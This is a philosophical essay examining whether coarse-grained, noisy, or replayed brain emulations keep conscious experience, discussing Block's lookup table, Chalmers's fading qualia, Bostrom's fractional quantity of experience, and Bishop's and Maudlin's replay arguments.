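Coarse-graining could in principle produce something very like Block's machine. We have already merged the box's two switches into one dial with three positions. If an engineer merges all of an emulation's parts this way, the result is a single part with an enormous number of states and a list of what to do in each. The engineer can then drop every difference between states that has no effect on future behavior. The person and the one-part machine now have the same organization at the coarsest grain, because we can also describe the person as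 a single part with states sorted by their effects on behavior. Chalmers allows descriptions nearly this coarse, and notes that the brain's two hemispheres probably realize a simple two-part organization if we choose the states suitably.

If "fine enough" means only that a description fixes behavioral dispositions, the one-part description qualifies. The machine is then a functional isomorph of the person, and organizational invariance implies that it has the person's experiences, a conclusion few people would accept. Requiring the grain of neurons and their inner workings would exclude the machine, but also most of the coarsened emulations we hoped to cover.

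A better way out is to notice that the objection to fading requires a system that misjudges its own experience. Joe's situation is strange because he judges his experience to be vivid when it isn't. A machine that looks up the words "bright red" hasn't judged anything, so if it has no experience, it isn't mistaken about that. Chalmers says something similar about the end of his own series, where "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong." The objection therefore supports constant experience only as long as the system's judgments stay the same, and it doesn't require us to call the lookup table conscious.

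We can't tell judgments from stored replies by observing behavior alone, but we can by interfering with the system. When a person judges that a uniform is bright red, that judgment affects how they describe the uniform, which scarf they would match with it and what they remember the next day. If we changed the judgment, all of these would change together. In a table, each reply has its own entry, so changing one entry changes only one reply. Similarly, jamming switch A off in the original box silences the buzzer for every sequence of light, while altering one of the 2,046 rows affects only one sequence. An emulation made of point neurons would presumably pass this test.

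Block imagines Martians who behave as humans do but whose minds work on different principles, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. A coarsened emulation that still draws inferences and forms judgments is much more like these Martians than like his lookup table.

Requiring preserved judgments narrows the argument, however, because judgments can disappear one group at a time. Suppose the engineer replaces only the emulation's answers about color with stored replies. It still says "bright red," but no internal state acts as a judgment about red, so its color experience could fade without any false judgment. The rest of the emulation might even form the true belief that it can no longer see colors and be unable to say so. Chalmers could dismiss Searle's trapped patient because the patient's brain was working exactly as before, but the emulation is not working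 as before, so it could be trapped in this way. Judgments can therefore start to change well before behavior breaks, and nobody could tell when from the emulation's behavior.

Some philosophers dispute the table's role in such arguments. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. If so, the machine's dispositions must differ from an intelligent person's, and coarse-graining couldn't produce it without passing the point where behavior breaks. A one-hour table does differ from a person in the sixty-first minute. But a longer table would delay that difference, so the time limit alone probably isn't what keeps the machine from being intelligent.

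Theories of consciousness also differ on the lookup table. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that, on a purely functional reading of this theory, even a giant lookup table could implement a workspace. Integrated information theory ties experience to how a system's parts causally affect one another, so two systems can perform the same function but differ in experience.

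*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) challenges any theory that denies experience to the table. In its argument, a program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs replaces a conscious system, so all the system's reports stay the same. If a theory predicts that the experience changes, the prediction conflicts with the reports, which are the usual evidence in tests of such theories. If the theory's predictions never change under such substitutions, they depend only on the reports, and the theory is trivial.

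This conflict counts against a theory only if the substitute's reports are evidence of experience, and someone who denies that the table has experience disputes that they are. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* describes a related reply, that healthy adults can confirm reports by their own first-person experience, while the substituted system would provide no such confirmation. If a theory requires judgments, another reason to ignore the table's reports is that they don't express any.

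### After behavior breaks

A drowsy person's experience fades, but the person doesn't believe they are wide awake. Chalmers gives two other cases in which experience and functioning decline together. One is a dog, which has a poorer experience of color than a human and a visual system that distinguishes fewer colors. The other is the series of ancestors leading from people back to trilobites.

Coarse-graining can produce a case like the dog's. Suppose the original person can tell apart 100 shades of red, numbered 1 to 100. The engineer changes the emulation to store shades 1 to 10 as one value, 11 to 20 as the next, and so on. The original person would say that uniforms in shades 41 and 48 look different, but the emulation says they look the same. It can still tell shade 48 from shade 52. If someone shows it a chart of all 100 shades and asks how many it can see, it answers 10.

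If its experience now contains 10 shades, the emulation is right about its experience. It may be wrong about the uniforms, just as a color-blind person may wrongly believe that two socks match, but that is an error about the cloth. The objection to fading relied on an error about experience, so the argument gives no reason here to expect experience to stay as rich as it was.

The change might be easy to miss. The 100 shades form 4,950 pairs, and the emulation fails to distinguish only the 450 pairs whose members fall in the same group of ten, so it would answer about 91% of randomly chosen comparisons correctly. A test with neighboring shades would quickly reveal the problem, because the emulation can distinguish only 9 of the 99 neighboring pairs.

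It matters that the emulation's reports have changed along with its ability to distinguish shades. If it distinguished only 10 shades but insisted that it saw 100, perhaps because it remembered having excellent color vision, it would be wrong about its experience, which would have shrunk to 10 shades. But this mistake would have an ordinary explanation, as blindness denial does, and Chalmers's generalization about accurate judgment applies only to unimpaired systems. If the engineer had coarsened only the emulation's vocabulary, it might name 10 shades but still arrange all 100 in the right order, and we would have little reason to think its experience had become poorer.

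The lack of an objection to fading doesn't prove that experience fades. The emulation might still experience all 100 shades but be unable to tell them apart, even when it compares them carefully. Its judgment would then also be oddly separated from its experience, though this is less surprising in a damaged system. The link between judgment and experience therefore gives some support to the view that experience stays the same before the breaking point and becomes poorer after it.

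An experience with fewer distinctions may still be just as vivid. Schwitzgebel (2024) remarks in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that it is natural to think of a pink experience as different from a red one but no less of an experience. Similarly, the emulation could see each of its 10 shades as vividly as the original saw each of its 100.

The effect of noise depends heavily on where the errors occur. If they occur early in vision, an emulation may see a red uniform as green and correctly report that it looks green. If they occur between judgment and speech, the emulation may see red but hear itself say "green." Two such emulations could misname colors equally often, so we couldn't tell from their mistakes alone whose experience had changed.

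Since different abilities break at different levels of noise, an emulation may also lose the ability to follow long arguments while its color judgments are still intact. Chalmers's generalization applies only to rational beings, but ordinary life suggests that impaired reasoning makes an error about experience less surprising only when the impairment would explain that error. A person who is too tired to follow a proof still knows whether a uniform looks bright red. Likewise, losing the ability to follow long arguments would not by itself explain why an emulation was wrong about whether its color experience had faded.

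### Whether to trust the judgments of intermediate cases

Schwitzgebel's main objection concerns the emulations whose behavior hasn't broken yet. Chalmers's argument is meant for people who doubt that Robot is conscious. Robot says that it has vivid experiences, so these people already suspect that such statements can be false, or that Robot isn't introspecting when it makes them. They can hardly put much trust in the same statements from a system that differs from Robot by one neuron. They could extend their trust in the original person forward along the series or their distrust of Robot backward, and nothing in the thought experiment determines how far either should go. Someone who doubts that a model made of point neurons is conscious has the same problem with an emulation that is 60% point neurons.

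Schwitzgebel also explains how the error could arise. Suppose one region of the brain introspects by querying the other regions and judging from their answers. If a silicon visual region has no experience of red but sends the usual signals, the introspecting region will conclude that red is being experienced. He compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its light green. Even a person with perfect eyesight would call the tree green. Real introspection is surely more complicated, as he acknowledges, but a coarsened visual region that sent the usual signals could mislead it in the same way.

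The best reply to the demand for consistency is that Chalmers doesn't use Joe's reports as evidence that Joe is conscious. Anyone who thinks Joe's experience fades already grants that he has some. The remaining question is whether a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience. Doubts about Robot don't settle that, because Robot may have no experience at all. But this reply doesn't answer Schwitzgebel's explanation of the error. If Joe's error is what we should expect from the signals his introspection receives, Chalmers needs another reason to think it couldn't happen.

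The accuracy of human introspection is not a very good reason to accept the principle that no healthy, rational being is systematically wrong about its experiences. The philosophy blog Vacchablogga points out that we learn what people experience mainly from their own judgments, so it is hard to check those judgments without going in a circle. Even if people do judge their experiences accurately, everyone so far has been made of ordinary human material, so their record fits a principle restricted to beings of that material equally well. For coarsened emulations, the rival principle would cover only beings with all the fine detail of human neurons. An outside observer couldn't test one principle against the other, since the emulation would report vivid experiences whichever was true.

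In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) expands his objection that saying Joe has no "functional pathology" begs the question. An experience of pink normally enables people to judge that they are seeing pink, and Joe's doesn't, which is a pathology in one ordinary sense of the word. Chalmers could avoid the word by listing familiar causes of bad introspection, such as distraction and self-deception, and pointing out that Joe has none of them. Block answers that leaving Joe's own condition off the list begs the question again.

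Block also describes patients who are paralyzed on one side and insist they are moving an arm even though they can see it isn't moving. These patients show other signs of trouble, such as falling over because they don't know that a leg is paralyzed. Block thinks a separation of experience from judgment needn't interfere with reasoning, since reasoning has its own mechanisms. The patients are weak evidence for this. Block says that nobody in the videos he has watched asks them whether they have the experience of moving the arm.

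Block's objection might seem stronger against a coarsened emulation than against Joe, because the emulation has lost some of the brain's detail, and that loss could be the pathology. But this has an awkward consequence for the original person. If removing the detail leaves every judgment unchanged, the person's judgments never depended on it. They would have called their experience bright red even without the detail responsible for the bright red, so their introspection did nothing to ensure that they were right.

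Chalmers raises a similar worry in his dancing-qualia argument. Small-scale properties of the brain change all the time without affecting how it functions, so if experience depended on them, it might change constantly without our noticing. Natural selection couldn't have prevented this, because a creature that is wrong about its experiences reproduces just as well as a functionally identical one that is right. Vacchablogga makes the same point about a being made of the wrong material.

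This seems to be the best reply to both Schwitzgebel and Block. It makes their position harder to defend, because people who hold it need some other reason to trust their own introspection. It doesn't refute either of them, since human brains may happen to contain whatever makes human introspection accurate. Block would say that a strange possibility is still a possibility. If the world had begun a moment ago with all its apparent records in place, his text message to himself about having run out of milk would be misleading, and past experience with reliable messages couldn't rule this out. That is true, but people still believe in the past despite it, and Chalmers claims only that massive error about experience is very implausible.

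How far one can rely on the reply depends on what is at stake. Vacchablogga considers it a practical reason to assume that judgment and experience go together when developing a theory of consciousness, because such a theory has to start from what people know of their own experiences. But a practical reason isn't evidence that the assumption is true. If chemists could develop a drug only by assuming something about how it works, their need for the assumption wouldn't make the drug safe. A theorist might reasonably assume that a coarsened emulation keeps its experience until its judgments change, but a person deciding whether to be replaced by one would want better evidence.

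## A noisy computer that happens to make no errors

A run is one execution of an emulation from a given starting state with given inputs. A noisy emulation usually drifts away from what a noiseless one would do, but occasionally every part gives the right output for a whole run. The emulation then passes through the same states as a noiseless one and says the same things about the basketball game. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that such a run might still contain less experience than a noiseless run, say 0.85 of a stream, even though the experience is no fainter or poorer. To see what this could mean, we need to start with his reasons for counting streams at all.

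### Two brains in the same state

Suppose two brains are identical down to the atom, and each would have a certain experience if the other didn't exist. Bostrom asks whether the pair has two experiences that feel exactly alike or one experience with two physical bases. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. This question is separate from how many people there are, since someone might hold that one person can have two identical experiences at once.

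Bostrom thinks the answer affects what we should do and believe, so the question isn't just about words. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so avoiding pain is no reason not to make it. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as he thinks the astronomical evidence suggests. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we did. Under Unification, each possible pain would exist exactly once, and nobody could cause or prevent any.

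His argument about belief also uses an infinite universe. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 K. If that is the true value, a few observers somewhere will still read 3.1 K by chance. Our reading is good evidence because most observers get the true value. But under Unification each precisely specified experience occurs only once, and there are presumably as many ways to experience a reading of 3.1 K as a reading of 2.7 K. Experiences of the two readings would then be equally common, so our reading would not be evidence of the true temperature.

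Bostrom adds that Unification would make your experience depend on brains in other galaxies. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34. A defender of Unification could answer that your brain and its duplicate would share the experience, so neither of you would lose it. It would still be odd if poking your finger with a needle added no pain to the world because of an event millions of years ago. The arguments from ethics and evidence mainly show that Unification would be very inconvenient, and Bostrom concedes that its defenders could look for other ways to avoid those consequences.

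The only explicit defender Bostrom found for the alternative to Duplication was Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. You never seem to move, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that Duplication requires only that there be an experience at each end of the table, as there is at every stage.

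### Where one computer becomes two

Bostrom next assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences. He imagines one that runs both a mind and its virtual surroundings, so that two copies would stay in step forever. We could split each of the computer's copper wires lengthwise by sliding in a thin sheet of insulation and pulling the two halves apart. If we did the same to every gate and memory cell, we would have two computers and, given Duplication, two streams of experience.

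Drawing an imaginary plane changes nothing, and neither does moving two halves that already work separately. The second stream must therefore appear when the insulation goes in. No current was crossing the plane, so the insulation doesn't change anything that actually happens. But if something blocked the upper half of the wire, the insulation would stop the current from flowing around the blockage through the lower half. The number of streams therefore depends on what the parts would do in circumstances that may never arise.

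*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea of a conscious computer, includes this splitting among them. It also questions why the insulation should be necessary, since the upper halves of the wires go through all the right states without it. Bostrom can answer that the upper halves have no separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal until the insulation is in place. Counting minds by their functional organization can go wrong in other ways. If someone made an exact copy of a person, Bostrom's method would correctly count two minds, but the philosopher Alexander Pruss argues in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* (2004) that standard functionalism implies there would be three, or perhaps only one.

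### Three ways to get lucky

If experience depends on what a system's parts would do, it may also depend on how reliably they would do it. Bostrom illustrates this with an AND gate, which should output 1 when both inputs are 1 and output 0 otherwise. The buzzer in our box works as an AND gate, since it sounds only when both switches are on.

A computer with unreliable gates will almost always make an error, as the earlier chain of 1,000 steps did at an error rate of 1% per step. Over 10¹⁴ steps, the earlier figure for one second of a brain's activity, the odds of a flawless run at that rate are about one in 10 to the power of 436 billion. Nobody will ever see such a run, but it is useful in a thought experiment because it lets us vary the reliability of the parts while everything the computer actually does stays the same.

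Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of lucky run:

- **No part malfunctions.** Each gate has a reliable core and a chance device that sometimes disables the core and picks an output at random. On this run, the chance devices never interfere. Every core does its job, so the computer really does run the program.
- **Some parts malfunction but give the right output by accident.** A chance device disables a gate that should output 1, and then happens to pick 1. Bostrom judges that the computer hasn't run the program here, because a chance process has only mimicked it.
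- **The parts are probabilistic by nature.** The gates have no reliable core to disable. Each simply has a certain probability of giving each output, and on this run every gate gives the likelier one.

His example of an inherently probabilistic AND gate has these probabilities:

| Inputs | Probability of output 0 | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | .99 | .01 |
| 0, 1 | .99 | .01 |
| 1, 0 | .99 | .01 |
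| 1, 1 | .01 | .99 |

A gate with a reliable core can have exactly the same probabilities. If its chance device takes over 2% of the time and then tosses a fair coin, the gate is wrong 1% of the time. In a flawless run of 1,000 operations on such gates, we should expect about ten of the right answers to be lucky guesses. Only about one in 26,000 flawless runs would contain no guesses.

Bostrom's verdict on lucky malfunctions therefore applies to nearly every flawless run on these gates, and it seems too strict. If chance devices had picked most of the outputs, we might well deny that the computer ran the program. But it is hard to believe that one correct guess among billions of operations would eliminate an experience. If the experience survives one guess but not a run made up entirely of guesses, it must be lost somewhere in between. Bostrom raises this problem only for inherently probabilistic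 gates, but it also arises here.

### Why the quantity would fall

A series of computers could all go through the same flawless run as the one with inherently probabilistic gates. The first computer's gates never err. The gates in each later computer are slightly less reliable, until those in the last are coin tosses that ignore their inputs. Pruss (2018) describes a similar series of 10,001 devices whose components all happen to do the same things for a day. He says the last device's outputs are no more the result of intelligence than a copy of *Hamlet* typed by monkeys. But consciousness can't require perfect reliability, because people are conscious and their neurons sometimes err.

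Experience must therefore be lost somewhere along the series. It can't disappear one piece at a time, with color going before sound, because all the gates are equally unreliable and nothing determines which piece would go first. Bostrom also finds a sharp cut-off implausible, where gates with an error rate of, say, 20% would produce a full experience and slightly worse gates would produce none. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as the gates get worse, while its quality stays the same.

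Quantity here means how much there is of an experience of a given quality. When two people have the same pain, there is twice as much of it as when one does, though neither feels it more sharply. If one unreliable computer had 0.85 of a stream of experience, two of them would have 1.7. Bostrom considers a pain that falls in quantity from 1 unit to 0.3 but feels just the same. He says there is less of it in precisely the sense that there is less pain when one subject has it instead of two.

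He says little about the possibility that the whole experience grows fainter at once, with colors and sounds fading together. This would be gradual and would affect every piece equally. The natural reason to reject it is that the computer goes through the same states as a perfect one. If it makes judgments, it judges that its experience is vivid, so a uniform fading would make it as wrong as Joe. So Bostrom's conclusion seems to depend on something close to Chalmers's own objection to fading.

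Bostrom gives two replies to the objection that an experience either occurs or doesn't. The first is that the physical process changes gradually from running the program to not running it, so it would be arbitrary for the experience to change abruptly. The second is that if Duplication is true, the existence of an experience was never a yes-or-no matter, because there can be one, two or more of the same kind. The second reply gives little support for fractional experiences, since things can vary in number without coming in fractions. The case for fractions therefore depends on the first reply.

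Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) give the idea some more recent support in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*. They argue that consciousness probably depends on processes too messy to guarantee whole numbers of subjects, and they have never seen a well-developed argument against fractional subjects from anyone who treats consciousness as part of nature. But they add that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject instead of some other fraction. They argue only that the number can be fractional or indeterminate, and Bostrom mentions indeterminacy as an alternative to his own proposal.

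Someone could instead reject the claim that the last computer in the series has no experience. All the computers do the same things on this run, and one might think that experience depends only on what actually happens. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* illustrates this view with the philosopher Colin Klein's example of anesthesia, which presumably works by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. On this view, even the computer that runs on coin tosses has the full experience, and the quantity of experience never falls. Bostrom can't easily accept that, because when he split the computer in two, the second stream of experience appeared without any change in what happened.

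### Doubling some of an experience

Bostrom describes another kind of partial experience that is easy to confuse with fractions of a stream. Suppose we double every gate in a perfectly reliable computer but join the outputs of each pair before they reach the next pair. There is still only one stream, because a single gate does far too little to have an experience of its own. Now suppose the doubled stretches run longer before they rejoin. Eventually each copy of a stretch does enough, for long enough, that it would have an experience if it existed alone, and that piece of the experience then exists twice.

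At the basketball game, for instance, there might be two experiences of the crowd's roar and one of everything else. If we divided the experience into ten equal pieces and doubled three of them, we could describe the total as 1.3 streams, but each piece would exist either once or twice. In the lucky run on noisy gates, by contrast, the roar, the red uniforms and the headache would each exist 0.85 times.

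Splitting a computer can also produce a truly fractional number of experiences. Suppose the insulation between the halves is imperfect and acts like a set of random switches that often let signals through. If every switch happens to block signals for a whole run, the halves work separately, but only by luck. Bostrom compares this to a program that runs only by luck, and he suggests that the second stream might exist to some degree, for a total of perhaps 1.78 streams. If the switches are set once at the start and left alone, this puzzle doesn't arise, because we can see which stretches of the circuit are separate and count the experiences they would have.

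### A way for Joe to fade without being mistaken

Chalmers argued that if Joe's experience faded, he would see pale pink and sincerely report bright red. Bostrom proposes that Joe might go on seeing bright red while there was less and less of the experience, so his report would be true. Joe also wouldn't resemble Searle's trapped patient, since he would have no new feeling of horror to express. Bostrom concludes that this removes one argument for organizational invariance, though he doesn't claim that the principle is false.

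Joe might still be wrong about how much experience he has if he assumes that he has one whole stream, but this mistake is much less surprising. If an exact duplicate of your brain existed in another galaxy, there would be two streams like yours, and you couldn't discover that by paying closer attention to how things feel. Chalmers's generalization about healthy, rational beings concerns what their experiences are like, not how many such streams exist.

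It is harder to explain why the quantity should fall in Joe's case. In the noisy computer it falls because the parts are less reliable, but Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced. Anyone who shares Bostrom's assumption that running the right program is enough for experience should expect Robot to have a whole stream of experience. Someone who thinks silicon can't support experience would need a separate reason to think the quantity depends on how many neurons are left.

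The order in which the surgeon replaces neurons also matters. Chalmers's surgeon works outward from a single neuron, so one region may be all silicon while the rest is untouched. If the surgeon starts with the visual areas, and each region's share of the experience falls in proportion to the neurons it has left, Joe will reach a point where his visual experience has a quantity of zero while he still hears the crowd. He will still judge, wrongly, that he sees bright red. To avoid this, the surgeon would have to scatter the chips evenly, or the quantity would have to belong to Joe's stream of experience as a whole. Bostrom's proposal therefore fits an emulation with the same noise in every part better than it fits Joe.

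### Whether the last step is a sudden loss

Mogensen objects that the proposal doesn't defeat Chalmers's argument, because Bostrom describes only the middle of the series. If the quality of the experience stays the same at every step, including the last, then Robot is conscious, as Chalmers says. If the quality stays the same until the experience ends at the last step, then a vivid experience disappears suddenly, and Bostrom doesn't dispute Chalmers's reasons for rejecting that.

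One possible reply is that the quantity approaches zero. A patch of bright red paint could shrink to nothing while staying equally bright at every size, and very little red would disappear at the last moment because hardly any would be left. Similarly, if each of a hundred billion neurons accounted for an equal share of Joe's stream, replacing the last one would remove only a hundred-billionth of the original stream.

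Mogensen could insist that this tiny remnant is still as vivid as the original, so replacing one neuron takes Joe from seeing bright red to seeing nothing. That is true, but every kind of fading has a last step, and Mogensen himself points out that Chalmers seems to allow that one small change could turn a very faint experience into none at all. The disagreement is then about whether one small change could just as plausibly end a very small amount of vivid experience. If fractional quantities of experience are real, it seems that it could, because Chalmers objected to a rich field of experience depending on one neuron, and almost none of that field is left at this point.

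The reply therefore works only for people who already accept fractional experience. A critic who thinks that 0.001 of a stream of experience makes no sense will see a full experience up to the last step and none after it. Another weakness is that, in the series of noisy computers, the quantity of experience reaches zero only when the gates' outputs are completely random. A computer whose gates were wrong 49.99% of the time would still, on a flawless run, have a tiny amount of experience as vivid as anyone's.

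### Two illustrative measures

Bostrom gives no formula for the quantity. The two measures below are not his and only illustrate how it might decrease. Let e be the probability that a gate with two possible outputs gives the wrong one.

The first measure is 1 − 2e, which is how much the correct answer changes the probability that the gate outputs 1. That probability is 1 − e when the correct output is 1 and e when it is 0. We can also read the measure as the fraction of the time that the gate would work perfectly if its output were a fair coin toss the rest of the time.

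The second is information capacity, which engineers use to measure how much a noisy line can carry. It gives the largest amount of information, in bits, that one use of the gate can convey about the correct answer:

C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

| Gate error e | 1 − 2e | Information capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
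| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures fall smoothly from one to zero, as Bostrom's argument requires, but their values differ in between. A quantity of 0.85 corresponds to a gate error of 7.5% on the first measure and about 2.2% on the second. At an error of 25%, the first gives more than two and a half times as much experience as the second. The argument that experience changes gradually gives no reason to prefer either measure.

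Capacity also has the defect that it rises again when e is above one half. It returns to 1 for a gate that is always wrong, because anyone who knows this can reverse the gate's answers. But a computer with such gates is reliably running a different program, so a lucky run of the original program on it should hardly count as a full experience.

Both formulas describe a single gate, but a mind has many. If we average over the gates, a computer whose gates err 1% of the time has 0.98 of a stream on the first measure, however long it runs. If we multiply, this falls to 0.13 after 100 operations and to about two billionths after 1,000. There is some basis for multiplying, since von Neumann's formula for a memory that gradually loses what it stores has the same factor of 1 − 2e per cycle. But multiplying would mean that a long experience exists to a much smaller degree than a short one, and that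 even tiny error rates would leave almost nothing of an ordinary minute. Averaging seems more sensible, though again nothing in Bostrom's argument settles which is right.

The result also depends on which parts we measure. In the earlier example of signals carried on bundles of 10,001 lines, gates that failed 16% of the time left about 38% of the lines wrong, but the majority in each bundle was practically always right. The first measure gives 0.68 for the gates, 0.24 for the lines and almost exactly 1 for the bundles. The bundles seem the best choice. Bostrom worried that a computer might match the program only by accident, but the majority in a bundle is right because of how the machine works. If bundles are the right parts to measure, error correction preserves the quantity of experience as well as behavior.

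It isn't always clear what counts as an error, either. A person who would choose tea 70% of the time isn't malfunctioning when they choose coffee. If a faithful emulation includes the brain's own randomness, a part with the right probabilities is working perfectly, and there is no reason to subtract anything for its randomness. An error has to be a departure from the original brain's probabilities. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering suggests weighing the different programs a physical system could be running by how simple they are, how reliable they are and how well they hold up in other circumstances. Reliability would then be one factor among several, but we would still have to choose the weights.

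### Noise that the program produces

An engineer would probably use programmed noise, which leaves the computer itself working perfectly. Suppose that on one run none of the random numbers triggers an error. That run looks like Bostrom's lucky run, in which no part malfunctions. The code that works out the right answer has done so every time, without interference from the code that adds errors. The emulation should then have a whole stream of experience, however likely errors were. If the random numbers come from a fixed list, the result wasn't luck, because repeating the same run would again produce no errors.

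However, a programmer could produce the same error rate in more than one way. One program could work out each answer and reverse it one time in a hundred. Another could skip the calculation two times in a hundred and toss a virtual coin instead. The modeled neurons would behave with the same probabilities in both emulations, but a flawless run of the second would almost certainly contain lucky guesses. By Bostrom's distinctions, the two emulations could differ in experience because of a programming choice that doesn't affect how any modeled neuron behaves.

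We could avoid this result by ignoring the code and describing the emulation only at the grain of its modeled neurons. At that grain, each neuron produces each output with some probability, like the AND gate in the table. Programmed noise would then reduce the quantity of experience, just as Bostrom thinks inherently probabilistic parts do.

Unreliable hardware raises the same question. The box's dirty contact may fail only when a speck of dust is in a certain position. If we include the dust in our description, the switch also has a reliable core and a chance device. If the laws of physics were deterministic, we could redescribe every noisy part this way, and nothing would be inherently probabilistic. Fractional experience would then exist only at a level of description too coarse to include the dust. At that level, a program that draws random numbers is as noisy as a faulty switch with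 the same error rate. Anyone who thinks that faulty switches reduce experience but programmed errors don't would need a reason to describe the program in more detail than the switch.

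## Replaying a recorded run and removing parts of the brain

In the series of noisy computers, the parts became less reliable while their behavior on one run stayed the same. An engineer can also keep a run fixed and gradually destroy the causal organization behind it, until each part would do the same thing whatever happened around it. The system's behavioral dispositions change early in such a series, but nobody watching this run would notice.

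Chalmers thinks experience depends on functional organization, so he should expect it to disappear when the organization does. Yet his own argument seems to rule out both gradual and sudden loss of experience.

### Deleting the responses a robot doesn't use

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, imagines a robot that looks at an unchanging red square and keeps reporting the square's color. The robot's program reproduces the fine-grained organization of a conscious system, so we suppose that the robot sees bright red.

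Wherever the program's next state depends on the input, the robot takes one branch and leaves the others unused. Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time until only the path the robot takes remains. The final robot goes through the same states and makes the same reports, but it would still report a red square if someone replaced the square with a green one.

We can do the same to the box with the buzzer. The version with a three-position dial has six rules, one for light and one for dark in each position. If the light comes on after a dark tick and stays on for ten ticks, the box uses only the three rules for light during those ten ticks. We can therefore make each rule for dark a copy of the matching rule for light without changing what the box does in that time. After the third change, the box no longer detects light and would start buzzing at the second tick even in total darkness.

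Anyone who thinks the final robot has no experience must accept that the experience faded or vanished somewhere in the series. Bishop finds this implausible because neighboring robots differ only in a branch that neither takes, so experience would have to depend on the presence of code that never runs. He concludes that all the robots have the same experience.

Bishop then argues that this is disastrous for functionalism, the view that mental states depend on functional organization. Once we know the input in advance, a run is just a sequence of states, and we can find any such sequence almost anywhere. Suppose a machine goes through states 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A car's mileage counter shows six readings in a row, which we can also label 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. If the right sequence is enough for experience, the counter has the experience too, and so does a rock that passes through enough different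 states. Bishop adapts this part of the argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

The step from the robot to the rock is weaker than the deletion steps, because we chose the labels ourselves. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) count a system as running a program only if the relevant states are real divisions within it that affect how it behaves and how it responds to interference. Someone could use a condition like this to deny that the rock is conscious without settling whether the final robot is.

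### Replacing neurons with recordings

A related series begins with an emulation watching the basketball game. We record every artificial neuron's output for one minute, then reset the emulation and run it again with the same inputs and the same random numbers, if the program uses any. In this run we swap one neuron for a replay neuron, which produces the recorded outputs at the recorded times regardless of its neighbors' signals. The neighbors receive the same signals as before, so nothing else changes. We continue replacing neurons until every one is a replay neuron.

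Chalmers's surgeon also replaced neurons one at a time, but each chip responded to its inputs as the original neuron would have. Replay neurons don't respond to their inputs, so if we showed the final system a game with green uniforms, it would still exclaim over the red ones in the recording.

A computationalist, who thinks that running the right program is enough for experience, will probably want to deny that a recording has experience. But then either switching a single neuron to replay ends a rich experience, or the experience fades while the emulation keeps calling the uniforms bright red. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible in Robot's case, and someone who accepts fading here has less reason to reject it for Joe.

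Holding instead that the recording is conscious makes it hard to deny that scattered neurons could be conscious too. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine recording all the neurons in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button. They then force the same neurons to fire in the same pattern, and she presses the button again. Since no neuron now influences any other, blocking her synapses, cutting out her visual cortex or eventually scattering her neurons far apart shouldn't matter, as long as each keeps firing on schedule. If the pattern of firing was enough for her to see green, the scattered neurons should produce the experience too.

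The idea comes from a story by Zuboff, who also imagined the two brains on the operating table. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that a computationalist can reject Zuboff's version as soon as the causal links between neurons are gone. In the normal brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not, but during the replay B fires regardless, so the neurons no longer carry out the program. This is a good reason to deny that the replayed brain is conscious, but it again raises the question of how the experience was lost.

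### Whether beliefs disappear along with experience

In a short reply to Bishop on his website, Chalmers grants that something like the gradual transition is possible. He describes the result as a "wind-up" system capable of only one run. He thinks the changes plausibly destroy the system's beliefs gradually, and the fading-qualia argument applies only when beliefs survive. If belief and experience disappear together, the system isn't mistaken about its experience as Joe was about his.

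This seems right about the end of the series. The final recording doesn't count as making judgments under the earlier test for telling judgments from stored replies, because changing one neuron's output doesn't affect any other neuron.

Bishop anticipated the objection that his final robot is insensitive to its input. He imagines a fault that disconnects the first robot's camera from the memory that holds its images, so that the memory always contains a red square. The robot would report red whatever was in front of it. But its program would read the same numbers and work as before, so its experience should be the same, as in a hallucination. Bishop takes this to show that insensitivity to input makes no difference to its experience.

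Chalmers answers that what matters is whether the processes inside the system are sensitive to one another. Switch B still depends on switch A if we fix the box's light sensor so that it always registers light, but not if we replace both switches with clockwork. He finds it most plausible that a blind person is conscious but a humanoid programmed in advance to go through a single series of brain states is not.

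The middle of the series is harder for a computationalist who denies that recordings have experience. Mallah (2009) points out in *The partial brain thought experiment* that we could replace the visual areas with recordings and leave the regions that form beliefs about experience untouched. Those regions would receive their usual signals and work as before. The emulation would believe that it saw bright red, even though, on this computationalist's view, it would have no visual experience. Replying that beliefs disappear doesn't help, because the regions that form this belief are unchanged.

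Chalmers could treat this emulation as impaired, like a patient who denies being blind, since much of its brain no longer responds to anything. Joe has no such defect, so Chalmers can consistently accept that the emulation is mistaken about its own experience while finding the same mistake incredible in Joe. But the argument then relies more heavily on treating intact organization as a sign of health, which Block rejected. The emulation is also an example of the misled introspection that Schwitzgebel described.

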